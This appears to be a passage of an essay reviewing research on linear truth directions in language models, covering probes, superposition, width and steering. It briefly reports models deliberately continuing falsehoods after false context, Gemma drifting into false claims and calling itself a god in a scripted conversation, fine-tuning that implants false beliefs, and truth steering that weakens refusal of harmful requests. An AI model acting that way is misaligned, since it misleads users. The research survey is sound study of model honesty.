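A probe trained to detect truth in one set of statements may fail on another because the direction that encodes truth can change with the task. Poulis and colleagues tested this with tasks of increasing difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes were almost perfect on single facts from the early layers, but could read arithmetic and counting only in later ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the model did encode their truth, but in a different direction. True and false equations with two or three operations were hard to separate. Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers to these tasks, so the model may not have solved them.

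Wording also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed related or unrelated sentences before a statement. A probe's estimate that some children are wet should rise after a sentence about children playing in water and stay the same after an unrelated sentence. The probes did respond to relevant sentences, but irrelevant ones often changed their estimates too.

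Truth probes handle changes in logical form better in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Their criterion was lenient, since any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on question answering.

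Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred much worse. Cho and colleagues found that they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions and claims. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. So a direction that works across datasets exists, but one dataset is often not enough to find it. Ying and colleagues reached the same conclusion about lying. Their probes for the five types of truth did little better than chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all their data worked for this case too.

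Truth takes up more dimensions when different kinds of material have their own directions at the same layer. Changes in direction between layers don't add to the count, because each layer has its own hidden state. The angles between directions can also exaggerate how many separate ones there are. Hidden states hardly vary along most of their dimensions, so two probes that differ only in those dimensions look unrelated but classify statements alike. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the data vary along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

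### Likelihood, coherence and common belief

All these counts are valid only if the probes detect truth and not a property that usually accompanies it, such as likelihood. True sentences tend to be more probable text. For Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log-probability from LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85, but for the negated statements it was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore tend to misclassify negated statements.

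Probes do this in early layers. The city probe that Poulis and colleagues trained had an AUC near 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, but it generalised well from the middle layers on. So the objection is good for early layers, where the probe may be picking up likelihood or just a close association between "Paris" and "France", but much weaker for later ones.

Misconceptions are a harder test because the likely answer is often false. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2-7B's own estimates of whether an answer was true had an AUC of 0.64, while Cho and colleagues' probe scored 0.94. The two did about equally well on three more ordinary datasets. Answer length explained almost none of the probe's success, and the probe still scored 0.926 on unseen paraphrases. But it was trained on TruthfulQA's labels, so it might partly be detecting what popular myths have in common. The poor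 transfer from TruthfulQA to other datasets makes this more plausible.

Coherence is a problem mainly for Burns and colleagues' method. Many properties besides truth give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, such as whether most people believe the statement or whether a person mentioned in the text believes it. Schouten and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that for any probe this method finds, an arbitrary other probe has the same loss. Labels remove this ambiguity only if they distinguish truth from belief. Marks and Tegmark's labels don't, because they cover uncontroversial facts that almost everyone who knows about them believes.

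Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical characters to separate truth from a speaker's beliefs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to answer as people such as Darwin, then measured how a probe scored claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The model played the characters convincingly, so the probe was not simply tracking the characters' beliefs.

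This does not rule out that the probe tracks present-day common belief, which is usually correct on these topics. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The scores for outdated claims support that caution. They were 0.43 after the training, so they must have been about 0.38 before it, well above the score of the average falsehood. The probe seems to rate claims that people once found believable as partly true.

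### The verdict and the work behind it

If the probes do detect truth, a model needs few dimensions to encode it. Eight dimensions would be about 1% of the width of GPT-2 small, and larger models are several times wider. If the probes instead detect a mixture of truth and common belief, the truth component may be harder to isolate, but nothing suggests that it would need hundreds of dimensions.

Representing a verdict, however, takes far less space than computing it. Whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany is a yes-or-no question, so its answer fits in one dimension. To find the answer, a model has to recall which country each city is in, keep count, and hold those intermediate results somewhere. It must also have learned where the cities are and stored that knowledge in its weights. Probes measure neither the space for intermediate results nor the capacity for facts, and either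 could run out while there was still plenty of space for the verdict.

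## Why training on text produces a truth signal

Probes find no truth direction in a network with random weights, so a model must acquire one during training. Before any training on human preferences, pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. Premise 4 would look strong if truth did not help with prediction, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a reason it might in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

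### True statements near true ones

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". Both mentions were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected if false mentions were scattered at random.

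These labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. In *MAVEN-Fact*, which introduced them, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge events from the text alone, without outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The stop is labeled "certain-false", though the sentence may be true. So the doubling shows that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster together, as they might in an article about a failed attack. The articles also come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to contain many runs of false claims. The hypothesis is plausible, but neither these labels nor these articles are suited to testing it.

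### What knowing the truth is worth

If the hypothesis holds, an artificial language can show how much a model gains by tracking truth. Every text has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "Australia Canberra France Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute. A hidden bit T determines whether a text is reliable. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and both attributes are random draws from all A attributes.

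Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes but ignores T. Its best prediction for y′ gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. When A is large, its average loss is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/A] = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A

where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ. A model that knows T has no loss on reliable texts and a loss of log A on unreliable ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log A. Knowing T therefore saves H(ρ).

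With logarithms to base 2, the saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. With 512 attributes, the smaller saving nearly halves the loss on y′, from 0.17 bits to 0.09.

About four fifths of that saving comes from the unreliable texts, even though they are rare. When ρ is 0.99, knowing T raises the probability of the correct attribute in a reliable text only from 0.99 to 1. In an unreliable text, it lowers that probability from 0.99 to 1/512, which spreads the probability over the other attributes and saves 6.6 bits. In this language, then, training rewards a model for tracking truth mainly because doing so lets it stop favoring the correct attribute in unreliable texts.

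### Cancellation and normalization

A model can infer T by checking whether y matches the attribute it has stored for x. Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer with a single layer can do this. The layer multiplies the vector of each token so far by a matrix W, averages the results, and adds the average to the current token's own vector. In the simplest version, each token has one vector for input and another for output, all perpendicular and of length 1. Leaving out some terms that depend only on position, and setting the remaining coefficients to 1, the trained matrix does the following:

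W · in(Australia) = out(Canberra) − in(Australia)
W · in(Canberra) = in(Australia) − out(Canberra)

The subject adds its stored attribute, and the attribute subtracts itself. For "Australia Canberra", everything cancels and the sum is zero. For "Australia Rome", the sum is

out(Canberra) − out(Rome) + in(Italy) − in(Australia)

which consists of four perpendicular pieces and has length 2.

The model then applies normalization, a standard transformer step that here divides the vector by its length. At the second token, the vector also contains the token's own input vector and a vector for its position, each of length 1. These contribute 1 each to the squared length. The sum from W, halved by the average, adds 0 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, giving totals of 2 and 3. Normalization therefore changes the position entry from 1 in both cases to 1/√2, or 0.71, for the true statement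 and 1/√3, or 0.58, for the false one. A probe can distinguish the two by applying a threshold of 0.64 to this entry. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false statements at this token.

Normalization also makes the next prediction sharper after a true statement. After "Australia Canberra France", Paris is the only stored attribute that has not cancelled, and dividing by a small length gives it a large logit. After "Australia Rome France", Canberra has not cancelled either, so it ties with Paris, and dividing by a larger length shrinks both logits. Some neurons in real models, known as confidence neurons, also adjust the sharpness of predictions through normalization.

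### Memorisation first, truth later

For their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every weight of a one-layer model of width 256 on a language with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability of almost 1, even when the first attribute was wrong. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, when a linear probe on the second subject began to separate reliable from unreliable texts. At about the same time, the model became less likely to give the correct attribute in unreliable texts, so it was less truthful after a false statement once it had a truth signal than it had been before.

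The truth signal emerged even though the model had only one dimension for every four tokens. It also appeared with other widths and numbers of facts, except at a width of 32. Making unreliable texts rarer delayed the signal, but it still emerged when ρ was 0.999. It did not emerge when every text was reliable, probably because the model learned to ignore the earlier tokens.

The same two phases occurred with ordinary sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple facts from CounterFact, made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, and joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false. Small transformers with several layers first memorised the facts and later separated true from false. Because the researchers built the co-occurrence into this text, the experiment shows what a model learns if the hypothesis holds but doesn't test whether it holds for real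 text.

The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on real text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested its checkpoints on CounterFact sentences that followed either a true or a false sentence.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe for true or false context (AUC) | Added entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
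| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The last column measures how much less certain the model's predictions are after false sentences than after true ones. Memorisation rises fastest early on, as in the small models, but the truth signal grows during memorisation rather than after it. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism shows that next-token prediction can produce a truth direction, but large models may well produce one differently.

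A model's ability to use truth can also come and go during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the model switched repeatedly between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. On a test of simple sums that could mislead a model into continuing a number pattern, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

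Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails. Even if they are right, the model's width was the same at all three checkpoints, so that width cannot have made the good scores impossible.

### After a false context

The same signal that helps a model recognise a false statement can also lead it to write another. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct language was about four and a half times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false sentences, and added three times that difference to the hidden states at layer 11. This tended to make the correct language more likely, even after false sentences.

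If the model represents the earlier sentences as false and adds another falsehood to match, its output may be fluent, but it is neither truthful nor honest. A wider model would not avoid this. In the artificial language, the correct attribute follows a false statement only 1/512 of the time, so a perfect predictor gives it that probability.

Conversations can change the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A probe for factual answers also began to rate false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its ratings of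 general facts stayed roughly the same. Lampinen and colleagues had trained the probe partly on prompts that ask for the opposite of the right answer, so that it would not simply detect which answer the model was about to give.

A role explains these results better than a single truth bit for the whole text. If Gemma had only inferred that the conversation was unreliable, its answers about general facts should have suffered too. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's ratings switched with the speaker, whereas science-fiction stories changed them much less. The direction that encodes truth may therefore partly encode what the current speaker would assert. That is harder to reconcile with the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, who used fine-tuning instead of a conversation to create historical characters. A truth probe's ratings of those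 characters' outdated beliefs barely changed.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so the correction that worked for Llama may not work everywhere. The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. If a shortage of width caused these shifts, they would more likely be largest in the narrowest model.

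Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth directions carry information from one sentence to the next. They moved a premise's representation along such a direction and checked whether the next statement's representation moved too. Their results suggest that context changes a model's judgment partly through these directions. Tracking reliability requires this influence, but errors can also spread through it.

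### Truthful speakers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. In their account, truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model groups these writers into a persona. The model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues accordingly. As in the artificial language, training favors this inference because identifying the kind of writer makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

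Part of the evidence comes from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. A probe given only the model's hidden states for a TruthfulQA question predicted, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers then raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help, which suggests that the model learned a general behaviour and not just new facts. But some of the gain may come from shortcuts, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters found that the share of truthful answers rose from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

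Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic in which every operator has a true and a false meaning, and each equation starts with its writer's name. If some writers in the training data were truthful about all operators, the model predicted that a new writer who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about a fourth. If each writer was truthful about different operators, it did not do so reliably. Just before the model answered, probes could read the true result with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96%, whether the named writer was truthful or untruthful. The model seems to compute both answers and output the one that fits the writer, so a false output does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the capacity to represent the true answer.

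The two accounts differ in which clues mark a text as unreliable. A persona can depend on style or source, so a model that relied on persona alone might treat a falsehood as true if it were written in the tone of an encyclopedia. The language Ravfogel and colleagues use has no style, so the only clue is whether a statement matches a stored fact. Real text contains both kinds of clue, and a model could use either.

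### Consistent falsehoods

The artificial language has only one relation between subjects and attributes, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained each CounterFact model on only one relation, so their results do not explain why one direction can work for both geography and arithmetic. They also made neighbouring statements either all true or all false, which real texts rarely do.

Treating falsehoods as random is a more serious simplification, because people who believe a myth tend to repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose every subject in the artificial language had one fixed false attribute. A model that ignored T would then have a loss of H(ρ) on y′, and a model that used T would have none. The reduction is still H(ρ), but T now only indicates which of two consistent sets of answers a text uses, and nothing in the prediction task marks one set as true.

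Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers by default when correct and wrong answers are equally common. The training text contained each maths problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against all the errors that could have occurred. Copying the frequencies in the text would give 50%. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the figure was 49%. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, still gave the correct solution modestly more probability when the errors were random, but not when they were consistent. The one exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct solution got 56%.

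Without outside knowledge, a model has little evidence of truth except frequency, and Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their language as the attribute that usually accompanies a subject. Further training can change what counts as usual. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on documents that assert false facts can make a model treat those facts as true. Clear signs that the documents were false weakened this effect only for egregious claims, but explicitly training the model to pretend that a document was true prevented it. If most texts in a corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the toy transformer would store Sydney as the capital. "Australia Sydney" would then cancel to zero, and "Australia Canberra" would leave the long vector that marks a falsehood.

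## Whether truth competes with other features for limited width

Representing truth can help a model predict text, but so can representing language, topic, tone and many other features. According to premise 3, all of these compete with truth for the same dimensions. If each feature needed its own dimension, a model of width 4,096 could represent only 4,096 features, and truth might not be among them.

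However, features can share dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews later research. Sharing dimensions adds noise, so Premise 3 depends on how much the noise affects truth, and whether it affects truth more than it affects other features.

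### How much noise features add to one another

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 at a width of 4,096. Suppose that a hidden state h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. Reading truth with its own direction t then gives

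t · h = x_truth + Σ x_i (t · w_i)

where x_truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the sum runs over the other active features, with values x_i and directions w_i. At a width of 4,096, each of them shifts the reading by about 1/64 of its own value. These shifts have random signs and partly cancel, so k active features with a value of 1 produce a total error of about √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the same estimate in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. Features that are absent from the text add nothing, however many of them the model has stored.

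If the error follows a bell curve and the model treats any positive reading as "true", it misreads a statement this often:

| Width | Typical overlap | With 100 active features | With 1,000 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1/16 | 5% | 31% |
| 768 | 1/28 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | less than one in a billion | 2% |

A shortage of width makes the truth signal noisier but doesn't remove it. If features are represented in random directions, the noise affects them all equally, so truth is at no disadvantage. The amount of noise depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which is hard to measure in a real model.

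The errors might not cancel. If 100 overlaps of 1/64 all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.56 and exceed the truth signal. Ruling this out requires k/√d to be less than 1, so the width must exceed k², or 10,000 in this case. This is roughly why, in the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features that explains the hidden state can do this with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

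Computing with features takes more width than storing them. Li and colleagues derive the width at which one layer can compute, for every pair of stored features, whether both are present. For a million stored features, of which 100 are active, their formulas put this width above 10,000. No real model needs all half a trillion pairs, so language models don't require this width. But the result suggests that a shortage of width would interfere with computing whether a claim is true before it interfered with storing the answer.

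### Which features a narrow network drops

The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list and then try to restore the original:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the simplest case, features A and B share one dimension, a single hidden number that A raises and B lowers. If only A is active, with a value of 0.8, the hidden number is 0.8. The network then restores A as 0.8 and B as 0, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If B is also active, with a value of 0.5, the hidden number is 0.3, so the network restores A as 0.3 and loses B. When each feature occurs independently in one text in 100, both are active in only one text in 10,000, so rare features can share a dimension with little error.

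A network that minimises its total error stores a feature if doing so removes more error than the added noise creates. This depends on how often the feature occurs and on its "importance", the literature's term for how heavily errors on it count. For a language model, importance is how much the feature helps predict text.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied how this balance changes with width in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. In their main experiment, the network had to store 10,000 equally important and frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Below a critical width, the network stored some features well and gave the rest almost no room, although nothing distinguished one feature from another. Above the critical width, it stored all of them. Even the narrower networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

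The transition occurs because the error from dropping a feature is the same at any width, while the noise from storing it shrinks as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues show that with n features, of which E are active on average, the critical width grows in proportion to

E · log(n/E)

which is about 265 in their experiment, before multiplying by a constant of order one. When they made some features more frequent than others, the network stored the most frequent ones first. Frequent features also took up more dimensions and received less noise.

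If language models behave this way, they should be fairly unlikely to lose a general truth feature. Truth is relevant wherever a text makes a claim, so the feature is frequent. Its importance is less certain, but the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues learned to track truth even when this saved only a small fraction of a bit. Features that concern one obscure town or treaty are more likely to be lost because they are rare. A narrow model might therefore keep a good general sense of truth but blur the details it needs to judge an unusual claim.

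### What the width scaling law leaves open

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect superposition to the performance of real models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. Networks with weak superposition stored only the most frequent features, and their loss came from the features they left out. When superposition was strong, the networks stored all features, and the loss came from overlaps between the features' directions. The squared overlap between two directions in d dimensions is about 1/d, so the loss also fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies.

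They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

loss = C/d^α + constant

where the constant covers everything that model size cannot improve, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts. With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

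The fit is good evidence that width matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because larger models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers must also contribute to the loss, and argue that the contributions from width and depth are probably similar in size and shrink together. Their evidence for superposition in real models comes from the rows of the output layer, with each token treated as a feature. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, but this does not measure how much a truth direction inside the model overlaps with other directions.

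Average loss is also a very poor measure of truthfulness. Suppose that one token in 1,000 decides whether a statement is true, and that a narrower model gives the right token a probability of 20% instead of 80%. The loss on that token rises by 1.39, but the average loss rises by only 0.0014. Predicting ordinary words very slightly worse would raise the average by the same amount. The scaling law would therefore look the same whether narrowing the model degraded truth more than other features, less, or equally. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on loss alone, since models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in abilities such as reasoning.

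Measuring the truth signal at several widths would be more informative. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in their one-layer models and found the signal at every width they tried except 32. At that width, the typical overlap between random directions is 0.18, about eleven times as large as at 4,096, so the failure is weak evidence about large models. The failure would support premise 3 only if the narrow model had learned everything else about as well as the wider ones. Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues' probes did better on a 14-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2 small, but those models also differ in depth and training data.

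Narrow models can evidently lose some features. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the narrow models' loss stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. A study of this kind would support premise 3 only if it showed that probes for truth deteriorate sooner than probes for topic or tone.

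### Truthfulness against refusal

Another way to look for competition is to push the hidden states along a truth direction and see what else changes. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* and found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

To find the direction, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, using a small adapter that could write along only one direction. Steering the model along this direction made it less truthful, and steering the opposite way made it more truthful. They measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject.

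| Strength of push toward truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At steering strengths up to 2, the model still refused nearly all harmful requests, but its accuracy hardly improved. Between 2 and 5, accuracy rose by 10.5 points while unsafe responses to AdvBench rose by 72.6 points. Truth and refusal may share a direction, or any sufficiently strong steering may disrupt refusal. Steering the model along random directions of the same length would test the second explanation.

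Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether wrong answers and refusals depend on the same attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. They switched off one head at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of right and wrong answers, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. The heads that supported wrong answers overlapped notably with those that supported refusals, and disabling 20 of the shared heads made more harmful requests succeed. This is only limited evidence of a shared direction, because each head writes a whole vector, so two features can use the same head and still have perpendicular directions.

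They also showed that a model can keep the two apart. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, on the output of the attention heads. They picked out the directions linked to refusal and excluded those that also tracked false answers. Then they fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions and, at each step, removed the part of the update that lay in the refusal directions:

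g_new = g − Π(g)

where g is the update and Π(g) is its projection onto those directions.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Seven ordinary tasks | TruthfulQA | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary adapter fine-tuning | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal directions protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

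With the refusal directions protected, the model became slightly more truthful and slightly safer, and it kept most of the gain on the ordinary tasks. Protection helped more when a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. In that case, 55.2% of responses to AdvBench were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.0% with protection, and the protected model again scored higher on TruthfulQA (37.8% against 34.0%). TruthfulQA is multiple-choice here, so the scores are not comparable with those in the steering experiment.

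Since the model's width never changed, a shortage of dimensions did not force it to give up refusal for truthfulness. But the protected model learned from commonsense questions, not from a strong push toward truth, so the experiment does not show that protection would have prevented the collapse in the first table. Another limitation is that the protected model also had 200 harmful prompts to learn from. And refusal differs from fluency, so even a forced conflict between truth and refusal would not establish the trade that premise 3 is meant to explain.

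### What steering toward truth costs

Other steering studies are more relevant because they measure the effect on a model's answers in general. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared eight methods in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They had judge models rate answers to TruthfulQA's open-ended questions for truth and for informativeness, which falls if a model avoids the question or writes nonsense. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check for wider damage.

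The simplest method in the table below is Activation Addition, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states regardless of their content. ODESteer adapts the added vector to the current hidden state. The team's own method, A-LQR, measures how strongly a hidden state already points along the truth direction, then adds a vector in proportion to the shortfall. It also uses a linear approximation of each layer to predict how this change will propagate through later layers, which lets it make smaller changes.

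| Model | Method | True | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No steering | 50.6% | 96.1% | 51.9% |
| | Activation Addition | 67.9% | 86.8% | 35.3% |
| | ODESteer | 66.2% | 95.9% | 52.9% |
| | A-LQR | 73.2% | 92.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | No steering | 47.4% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| | Activation Addition | 65.3% | 90.8% | 46.6% |
| | ODESteer | 64.1% | 97.3% | 59.6% |
| | A-LQR | 65.8% | 96.7% | 65.0% |
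| Qwen-2.5-14B | No steering | 55.2% | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| | Activation Addition | 62.0% | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| | ODESteer | 75.0% | 95.4% | 78.1% |
| | A-LQR | 80.8% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Steering Gemma-2-2B with Activation Addition raised its truthfulness by 17 points but lowered its informativeness by 9 points and its MMLU score by 17. ODESteer made the same model almost as truthful, with almost no loss of informativeness and no drop in its MMLU score. Most of the loss under Activation Addition therefore came from the steering method and not from the model's width.

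A push of length 10 along one direction in 4,096 dimensions changes the reading of a typical unrelated feature by only 10/64, or about 0.16. A crude push still does damage, partly because the vector rarely captures truth alone. If the truthful examples used to find it are also more formal or more cautious than the untruthful ones, the push changes those features too. A fixed push can also move a hidden state that already represents truth strongly far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

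A vector made from the difference of means can also miss part of what distinguishes truth from falsehood. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out that two groups of hidden states can have the same mean but differ in how widely they vary. Suppose a feature is near zero for true statements but strongly positive or strongly negative for false ones. If its average is zero in both groups, the vector leaves it out.

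Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) object to adding one steering vector to every part of a model, because most parts are unrelated to the behaviour being steered. In *Steer2Edit*, they use the vector to find the attention heads and neurons that contribute to truthfulness, and edit only their weights. Each edit changes a component's output only along the truth direction. They tested Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. At equal performance on maths, programming and commonsense questions, their edits did 9.8% better on this test than the best steering method they compared. A few attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

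Even the better methods can lower MMLU scores. A-LQR raised Qwen-2.5-14B from 55.2% to 80.8% true answers, but the model lost 7 points on MMLU. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, truthfulness rose from 57.0% to 86.8% and informativeness stayed at about 97%, but the MMLU score fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. Skifstad and colleagues tuned the methods for truthfulness without looking at MMLU, so a gentler setting might have reduced the loss. With A-LQR, Llama-3-8B lost nothing on MMLU and Gemma-2-2B lost 3 points, whereas one would expect small models to lose the most if the losses came from a shortage of width. However, both also gained less truthfulness than the Qwen models.

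Truthfulness did not have to come at the expense of fluency in any of these results. Informativeness is only a rough substitute for fluency, because an answer like "I have no comment" is fluent but uninformative. But broken sentences would also have made a model's answers less informative, and the better methods reduced informativeness only slightly.

### When less rank gives better facts

If crowding makes models inaccurate, taking away some of their capacity should make them less accurate still. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found a case of the opposite in *The Truth is in There*. They took GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and replaced one of its weight matrices with a simpler one of lower rank. Any matrix is a sum of simple components,

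W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

where the singular value σ_i gives the strength of each component. Sharma and colleagues kept the strongest components and deleted the rest, without any further training. Doing this in the early layers did harm. In the later layers, deleting components from the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, raised the accuracy of GPT-J on CounterFact from 13.3% to 24.1%. Answers that were already correct also became more consistent when the team rephrased the questions.

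GPT-J became slightly worse at ordinary prediction. Its perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0, which means that the average token received about 4% less probability. This is among the clearest examples in the literature of a trade-off between factual accuracy and the prediction of human text. But the model predicted text better at full rank, and reducing its rank made it more accurate.

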